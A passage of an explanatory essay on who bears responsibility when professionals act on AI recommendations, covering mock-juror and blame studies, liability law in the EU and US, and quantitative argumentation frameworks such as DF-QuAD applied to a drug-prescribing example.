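| AI also missed it, plus how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist's defence was not significantly helped by an AI that missed the same abnormality, unless jurors knew the AI's error rate. When the AI found an abnormality the radiologist had missed, jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist. Telling jurors how many of the AI's alarms are false reduced this effect. In the cancer case, the share who sided against the radiologist fell from 78.7% to 73.1%.

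Bernstein suggests people think of AI as magic and forget that it makes errors. The jurors also had a better reason to be harsh, because the alarm gave the radiologist grounds to look again. But the jurors knew the alarm was correct, which the radiologist could not have known. If most alarms are false, dismissing one after a careful look can be reasonable even if it turns out to be correct.

Jurors also seem to care how the radiologist used the AI. In a March 2026 follow-up described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist still missed the bleed. Of nearly 300 mock jurors, 75% found against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% did so when the radiologist read it both before and after, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.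 Having doctors form their own view first may protect them from blame as well as from over-reliance.

Treatment decisions produced smaller differences. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 American adults stories in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The patient has ovarian cancer, and the physician gives either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. These are the American averages for how reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7:

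| Dose given | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI added 0.42 points whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose added another 0.29 points, whether or not the physician followed the AI. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people in all three samples judged it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. Yet every average rating was above the middle of the scale, so even the lowest-rated decision seemed defensible.

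Some evidence from mock jurors supports a physician's belief that agreeing with the software is safer for her. However, mock jurors read a short summary, while actual verdicts also depend on expert testimony and the law.

### How responsible the users feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a supposed AI left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject every action. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever they chose, and they then rated their own responsibility.

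People with a single available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt that they had known less and had less effect on the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The single-action group did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. It was also the only group whose decisions were significantly more accurate, so the design that most improved safety also weakened the overseer's sense of responsibility.

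The physician's screen resembles the version with one action because she can only approve or reject the recommendation. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, so they apparently did not see rejection as much of a choice. The comparison is imperfect because rejecting everything could not save the drone, whereas declining to prescribe may be right for the patient.

Douer and Meyer's students also rated their own contribution lower when they had a better aid. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars in which people said they accepted responsibility for operating the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

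Most of these findings are compatible with the lending experiments because the studies made different comparisons. Faas and colleagues compared people who all worked with an AI but had more or less choice. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A loan officer who can only approve the AI's recommendation might feel less responsible than one with a real choice, but still more responsible than one who can share the blame with a human colleague.

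Studies disagree about whether AI gives people an extra excuse for their own mistakes. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. In the fourth lending experiment, participants judged themselves 8 to 10 points less harshly than an employee called Jo, but the difference was about the same with a human teammate as with an AI.

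For the physician, the worst combination is to feel little responsibility when she signs and to receive most of the blame afterwards.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology by keeping it looking faultless.

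Elish's evidence comes from accidents and their press coverage. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading, but early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Soon after the Uber crash in 2018, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking.

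Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

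Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested it more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). Each of 250 participants read about a car that drives itself for a long time, suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes when the driver fails to. The driver was either paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive drivers on a 100-point scale. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. Overall, participants held the driver roughly 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer.

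It is fair to blame a driver who chose to read the news, because that choice left the driver unable to respond. Equal blame is harder to justify for a driver whose mind wandered, because people are bad at staying alert when a machine leaves them nothing to do.

The hospital experiments also support Elish, because participants held the nurse no less responsible when the system failed the conditions for human control. However, they largely excused the nurse who had no part in the decision, and the reviewer who mainly checked procedure received less blame than one who did the analysis. Perhaps people notice what a role formally allows but give too little weight to what someone in that role could realistically do. The lending experiments are weaker evidence for a crumple zone, since nothing in the story suggests that the employee lacked control. The radiologists are not a good example either,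 because they could examine the scans themselves.

### Blame that people deserve

Ratings alone cannot show whether any of this blame is unfair, because that judgment requires a standard of fair blame. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer because the story gives no reason to single out either teammate. This assumes that software can bear half the responsibility. If Porter and colleagues are right that it can bear none, an even split is also wrong. The bank may be at fault and the employee blameless, but participants could not give that answer.

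Beckers and colleagues offer a more plausible standard, that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. This would excuse the physician if the software had hidden the second bleed from her, but it needs an exception for people whose lack of control over the outcome is their own fault, such as a physician who has stopped opening records.

Public opinion still matters to a hospital, because people may not accept rules that assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary to them. Whether unfair blame can be corrected may depend on what people learn about the system. In the hospital experiments, people who saw evidence of bad design blamed the board more but did not blame the nurse less. Mock jurors, however, were more lenient towards radiologists when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The physician might therefore gain more from publishing the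 software's error rates than from showing that the clinic chose poor software.

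## How law divides liability among users, deployers and makers

If the man dies of a bleed, his family could sue the physician, the clinic that bought the software, or the company that made it. Courts would ask whether the physician took reasonable care, whether the clinic organised her work properly, and whether the product was defective. These tests are separate, so all three parties could be liable for the same death, or none of them.

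### Professionals who use a machine's advice

A physician is negligent if her care falls below the legal standard, which courts usually base on the practice of competent doctors. In England, under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. Many American states also start from professional custom. Neither approach makes an exception for software, so a physician cannot defend a prescription just by showing that software recommended it. She would have to show that a competent doctor could have relied on the recommendation after the same amount of checking.

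*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers cases in which an AI recommends standard or unusual care, rightly or wrongly, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. It concludes that she generally risks liability only if she departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. If the software correctly recommends an unusually low dose, but she gives the usual dose and the patient bleeds, she is probably safe from liability. If she gives the low dose and the patient has a stroke, she may have to defend her decision. The legally safest way to use the software is therefore to confirm what she would have done anyway, which loses the benefit of its advice when that advice is better than standard care.

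Courts sometimes require a precaution before it becomes customary. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient could make the same argument against a hospital that refuses to use a diagnostic system far more accurate than its doctors. Results like those from Microsoft's benchmark strengthen that argument, though a court would probably want evidence from real patients too.

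The family would also have to prove that a careful check would have prevented the death. If the second bleed was recorded on a page that the physician could have opened in a minute, the family would have a good chance. If it was in another hospital's records and she had no reason to ask for them, her failure to open the man's file made no difference, and the claim against her would fail.

She must also discuss the options with the man. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant. She still has this duty when software has already weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, because the man may weigh them differently.

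Courts have found lawyers' responsibility easier to judge. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer researched an injury claim against an airline with ChatGPT, which produced several fake judicial decisions. A colleague signed the brief that cited them without reading them, and both men stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The colleague had never used the chatbot, but he was at fault for certifying research he had not checked.

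A lawyer's signature is a good safeguard because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and no competent lawyer cites one without reading it. The physician can't look up in a database whether this man should have the drug, so a court has to decide how much checking was reasonable before it can decide whether she did enough.

### Organisations that deploy the software

The clinic may have to pay for the physician's negligence because it employs her. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it gives her only twenty seconds for each recommendation. The European Union's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone comes to harm. Under the Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a *deployer*, and one that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name is a *provider*.

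The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Depending on what they record, those logs could later show how often the physician overruled the software and how long she spent on each case.

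The duty about automation bias is modest, because a person can know about the tendency and still have no time to resist it. It still has some value, since people in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues checked more when they knew what errors to expect. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A clinic could plant a few wrong recommendations among test cases and count how many its staff catch, but neither article requires this.

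None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The physician's software would normally belong to the second group.

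Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that installs the software in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 or 26 applying. The exemption also gives the maker a reason not to redesign the software, even where a redesign would make it safer.

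Article 26 will also require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them, but only for the uses in Annex III. Article 86, which has the same limit, gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and of the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant could use both rights, but the man with atrial fibrillation would have to rely on medical law. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but none of that money goes to the person harmed.

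### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, with safeguards such as a right to have a human intervene. For years, the obvious way to avoid the article was to have an employee approve the machine's output, so that the decision was no longer solely automated.

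The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information and maintained that it merely supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions.

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. A computer had produced the score and a refusal of credit is significant, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score can be a decision. The Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the scores and refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. It held that, in such circumstances, producing the score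 is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the lender could not have explained the score to OQ, and SCHUFA would not have had to. According to Michalsons, the Court of Justice then sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allows such scoring.

A bank employee's signature is therefore not enough to keep a loan refusal outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how strongly the employee draws on the score, and the court set no percentage. If she refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, she may be copying the score or noticing the same missed payments that lowered it. Records of agreement alone are not enough to tell which, as with Douer and Meyer's responsibility share. The bank would have better evidence if her files recorded what she considered besides the score.

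It is less clear whether the ruling covers the physician's software. SCHUFA passed its score to another company, whereas the clinic runs the software on its own patients. A patient can also refuse a drug that the software recommends, but a loan applicant has no such choice when a lender rejects them. The ruling would fit better if the physician almost never offered a treatment that the software recommended against.

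In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might.

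American health insurance has also had a dispute over whether human review was only nominal. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used PxDx, a program that flags mismatches between a diagnosis and a test or procedure. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it checks claims only after patients have had the treatment.

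In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a California lawsuit, patients argued that their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and that signing off denials in batches did not meet that requirement. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has required a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity. But the Cigna doctors were licensed too, so a rule about who decides will achieve little unless regulators also check how long each decision took and what the reviewer read.

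### Makers of the software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will change the rules for makers of products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a directive from 1985. The new directive expressly includes software and imposes strict liability, so the family would have to prove that the software was defective, that the man suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless.

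Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, and twelve others had drafts. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, judges can only interpret existing law to be consistent with the directive as far as possible.

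A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed would not prove this, because nobody is entitled to expect software that never makes mistakes. The family would have a stronger case if they could show that the software regularly overlooked bleeds recorded in doctors' free-text notes. They could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results, and if the company refused, the court would presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family have shown that what they allege is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

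These rules would remove one of the excuses in Matthias's example of the lift that retrained itself. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. A maker also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software still within the maker's control. But the maker is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence leaves part of the responsibility gap in place, but countries may exclude it, and Finland will continue to do so.

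The physician's mistake would not reduce what the maker owes the family. Under Article 13 of the directive, a maker remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards, depending on national law. The clinic could also count as a manufacturer if it developed the software for its own use or modified a bought system enough to create a new hazard.

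The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover being refused a loan or job. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand to act on a customer's behalf will similarly be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Someone unfairly rejected by a recruiting system has to use other law, such as the rules against discrimination or the GDPR's right to compensation.

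The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with claims that depend on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough regulation. Kokalari's answer addresses companies' duties but not victims' need for compensation, because the AI Act provides for fines and not damages.

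### A verdict that divided the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide liability between a user and a maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for his dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Unlike a decision aid, Autopilot steered the car itself while McGee was supposed to supervise. But the legal question was similar, since Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had overstated what it could do.

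In August 2025 the jury in Miami found both at fault and put the compensatory damages at about $129 million.

| | Driver | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the compensatory damages | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |

Florida uses comparative fault, under which each party generally pays only for its own percentage. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, so Tesla did not have to cover his part. The jury awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, against Tesla alone. They make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay, so the 33% is a poor guide to what the verdict cost the company.

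Under the European directive, if a court found Autopilot defective and divided fault and valued the harm in the same way, Tesla would owe the victims all $129 million and would have to pursue McGee for his two-thirds. The total would be smaller because the directive provides for no punitive damages, but the victims would not depend on whether a private driver could pay his share.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and found that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla and objecting to what it considers a new duty to adopt non-standard features in cars. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive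 award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it counted the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the award.

### Blaming the machine in court

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to users, deployers and makers alike. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A clinic in Los Angeles, for example, could not escape liability for the man's death by arguing that the software had acted on its own.

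AB 316 leaves other defences available. The clinic could still argue that the software did not cause the death, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that someone else was more at fault. The law also creates no new grounds for liability, so the family would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### What the rules encourage people to do

Negligence law can give the physician a reason to follow advice that she thinks is wrong. Suppose she expects a successful claim after 4% of harmful prescriptions but after 10% of harmful refusals, because a refusal puts her on record as having overruled the software. If p is the chance that the drug seriously harms the man and w is the chance that waiting does, then her own risk is

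0.04p if she prescribes, and 0.10w if she waits.

Prescribing is safer for her whenever p is less than 2.5w, so she could protect herself by giving him a drug twice as likely to harm him as waiting. The percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for real claims, but any difference between them has this kind of effect. The mock jurors who rated chemotherapy decisions did find it more reasonable to follow an AI's advice than to reject it.

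A clinician who departs from standard care exposes herself to liability, so she is safest following the software when it recommends standard care and rejecting it when it recommends something unusual. A hospital can weaken both incentives by requiring a short written reason whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation, so that neither choice looks like the exception in the record.

Deployers have an incentive to appoint a human reviewer because doing so costs little and looks like oversight. The SCHUFA ruling reduces what a company gains from a token reviewer, and Article 26 will eventually require the reviewer to have real authority. Until then, the main pressure on a European clinic to give its physician enough time for review comes from ordinary negligence claims, which patients can bring only after they have been harmed.

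A maker can try to shift the risk to the physician by warning her to verify every recommendation. This works better in the United States, where the learned intermediary doctrine usually lets the maker of a drug or medical device meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. In the EU, the physician's failure to verify would not reduce the maker's liability to the family, and no contract can limit it. But a maker with more bargaining power than the clinic may still be able to get a contract that requires the clinic to reimburse it.

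American regulation gives makers a better reason to keep the physician involved. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is intended to let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption encourages companies to show that basis but does not require hospitals to give physicians time to review it.

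## How an argumentation framework represents and settles a disagreement

A physician can review the basis for a recommendation only if she can see it in a form she can follow and dispute, such as an argumentation framework. The framework consists of a set of arguments, the relations between them, and a rule, called a semantics, for working out which arguments to accept.

Most of the field goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In Dung's example, a man and a woman whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. He says that talks are impossible because her government does not recognise his. She replies that his government does not recognise hers either. He answers that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing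 to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he wins because nobody has answered his last objection, whether or not it is true.

### Attack and defence

Suppose a blood test suggests that the man with atrial fibrillation has failing kidneys. The drug could then build up in his blood and make him bleed. This is a contraindication, a reason not to give a treatment to a particular patient. The physician then learns that the laboratory's equipment was faulty that day. She now has three arguments:

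- *Prescribe*: he should have the drug because his heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke.
- *Kidneys*: he should not have it because the test shows that his kidneys are failing.
- *Faulty test*: the result is unreliable because the equipment was faulty.

A Dung framework records only a set of arguments and which of them attack which. Here, *kidneys* attacks *prescribe*, and *faulty test* attacks *kidneys*. The wording of the arguments does not affect the calculation.

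Before the physician hears about the equipment, she has no argument against the contraindication, so she should accept *kidneys* and reject *prescribe*. The news about the equipment defeats *kidneys* and makes *prescribe* acceptable again, which is called reinstatement. She has lost her reason for thinking the man's kidneys are failing, but the news doesn't show that they are healthy. A second test could defeat *prescribe* again.

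Dung makes this precise with three definitions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. It *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set containing *prescribe* and *faulty test* is admissible, but *prescribe* alone is not, because *kidneys* attacks it and it does not attack *kidneys* back. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members that could conflict or need defending.

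### When two arguments attack each other

A framework usually has several admissible sets, so a semantics is needed to select among them. The *grounded* semantics is the cautious one. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing to add. Here it accepts *faulty test*, then adds *prescribe*, then stops. The *preferred* semantics selects the admissible sets that no larger admissible set contains, which here gives the same two arguments.

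The grounded and preferred semantics give different results when two arguments attack each other and no other argument settles the conflict. Dung uses an old puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests he was. The physician faces something similar if one argument favours the drug to prevent a stroke and another favours waiting to prevent a bleed. She can't do both, so each argument attacks the other. The grounded semantics accepts neither, because it starts from unattacked arguments and here there are none. The preferred semantics produces two sets, each containing one of the arguments.

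She needs both the grounded result, which shows that the arguments so far do not compel either choice, and the preferred sets, which show which choices she could defend. If her software reported only the grounded result, she could not distinguish this decision from one in which there was no case for either option. If it reported only one preferred set, it would present an open choice as settled. Kozlovski objected to meaningful human control on the ground that reasons can leave more than one option open. A framework with both semantics can at least show her when that has happened, if someone has entered the right arguments.

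An argument can also be accepted while a dispute between other arguments remains unresolved. Suppose two specialists agree that a blood result is abnormal, but one blames the kidneys and the other the liver. Their diagnoses attack each other. Both also attack the claim that the normal dose is safe, and that claim attacks the proposal to reduce the dose. The grounded semantics accepts nothing, but the reduced dose is in both preferred sets, so the physician can choose it before she knows which specialist is right. An argument is usually called *sceptically* accepted if it is in every preferred set and *credulously* accepted if it is in at least one (Ho, de Boer and colleagues, *Abstract Argumentation for Hybrid Intelligence Scenarios*).

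Ho and colleagues also describe how software can replay the reasoning as a game in which a proponent makes a claim, an opponent attacks it, and the proponent tries to answer. The physician could follow the case for the drug this way without learning any definitions. Ho and colleagues surveyed 21 research projects on combining human and machine intelligence and found that 14 had to handle conflicting information. They judged argumentation suitable for 10 of those 14. This shows that researchers could use it widely, but not that it would improve anyone's decisions.

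### Support and base scores

In a Dung framework, any attack that nobody answers succeeds completely. If the man's neighbour says the drug is poison and someone enters this as an argument, it defeats *prescribe* as thoroughly as the kidney test did. The physician can answer it, but she cannot record that it is weak, or that one argument supports another.

Later frameworks extend Dung's. In value-based frameworks, an attack can fail if the audience cares more about the value behind the attacked argument than the value behind the attacking one. Bipolar frameworks add a relation of support alongside attack. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) also gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before considering the arguments for and against it. A semantics then calculates each argument's final strength. *How Many Properties Do We Need for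 Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) treats Dung's framework as the special case of a QBAF with no supports and the maximum base score for every argument.

Researchers do not agree on what a base score measures. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) says it can represent, among other things, the votes for an argument in an online debate or confidence in the source. Henry Prakken distinguishes logical, dialectical and rhetorical aspects of an argument's strength, and argues that anyone who proposes a numerical semantics must say which aspect the numbers model.

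To the physician, a score of 0.9 for the contraindication might mean that the test is probably right or that failing kidneys are a serious objection to the drug. A test's reliability doesn't determine how serious its finding is. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a version that could separate the two by also giving each attack and support a weight, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. The physician could then use the base score for the test's reliability and the weight for the seriousness of kidney failure.

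### The DF-QuAD formulas

One of the most popular semantics is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues designed it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* for problems such as whether a building's management system or its occupants should control the ventilation. DF-QuAD removes the sudden jumps in strength that an older method, QuAD, could produce. In QuAD, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters might have a strength of 0, and adding one weak supporter could raise it abruptly.

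It first combines the strengths of all the supporters into a total, and does the same for the attackers:

total = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ are the final strengths of the arguments on that side. A side with no arguments has a total of 0. If s is the supporters' total and a is the attackers' total, then

final strength = base + (1 − base) × (s − a), if s is at least a

final strength = base − base × (a − s), if a is larger

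An argument's score rises from its base score part of the way to 1 if its support is stronger than the attack on it, and falls part of the way to 0 if the attack is stronger. The calculation starts with arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works up to the option.

Suppose *prescribe* has a base score of 0.5, which favours neither side. It has two supporters. *Symptoms match*, at 0.6, is the argument that the man's symptoms fit the condition the drug is for. *The drug works*, at 0.8, is the argument that it helps patients with that condition. The supporters' total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, so the strength of *prescribe* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96.

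The formula for the total also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events will happen, but arguments are often not independent. If someone enters *symptoms match* twice in different words, the total rises from 0.92 to 0.968 even though the physician has learned nothing new.

### Where the attack goes

Now add *kidneys*, with a base score of 0.9. Someone has to decide what it attacks.

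It could attack *the drug works*, on the grounds that the drug does not work properly in a man whose kidneys cannot clear it. The strength of *the drug works* then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The supporters' combined strength becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.632, and *prescribe* has a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.816.

It could also attack *prescribe* directly, because the drug may harm him however well it prevents strokes. The supporters' total stays at 0.92 and the attackers' total is 0.9, so *prescribe* ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51.

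Both versions have the same evidence and base scores, and a single arrow makes the difference between a confident recommendation and a near tie. An attack on a supporter can at most cancel that supporter. Even with a score of 1, *kidneys* could only reduce *the drug works* to 0, and *symptoms match* would still keep *prescribe* at 0.8.

The direct attack is the better model for this contraindication, since the drug can be very good at preventing strokes and still be wrong for this man. The indirect attack is easy to choose by mistake, because "works" can mean either "prevents strokes" or "would do him good", and *kidneys* is an objection only to the second. Both versions look reasonable in a diagram, so the physician should check what each attack targets as well as whether the arguments are true.

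Answering the contraindication now restores the option only partly. If *faulty test* has a strength of 0.7, it lowers *kidneys* from 0.9 to 0.27. If *kidneys* attacks *prescribe* directly, *prescribe* then rises from 0.51 to 0.825. In Dung's framework, *prescribe* would recover completely.

### How the strengths combine

Another common semantics, quadratic energy, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the difference is d, then E = d² ÷ (1 + d²) is how far the argument moves, as a fraction of the distance from its base score to 1 if d is positive, or to 0 if it is negative. Applying both semantics to *prescribe* gives these results:

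| Contraindication | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0.9, attacking *the drug works* | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.9, attacking *prescribe* | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, attacking both | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1.0, attacking *prescribe* | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a strength into a decision. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) accept a claim if its strength is above 0.5, though they did not test whether another value would work better. If the clinic used the same threshold, the man would get the drug in the last two cases under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD.

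*Kidneys* may not be able to attack both arguments, because Freedman and colleagues allow only one path from each argument to the claim at the top. A user would have to enter the contraindication twice.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, using a debate about AI and jobs. A claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under Euler-based semantics. They also report 0.62 for a fourth semantics, modelled on neural networks, but the formula they print for it gives 0.35. Using 0.35, all four semantics reject the claim at a threshold of 0.5, so the choice of semantics matters most in close cases, which are also the cases where a physician is most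 likely to want help.

### Contraindications as vetoes

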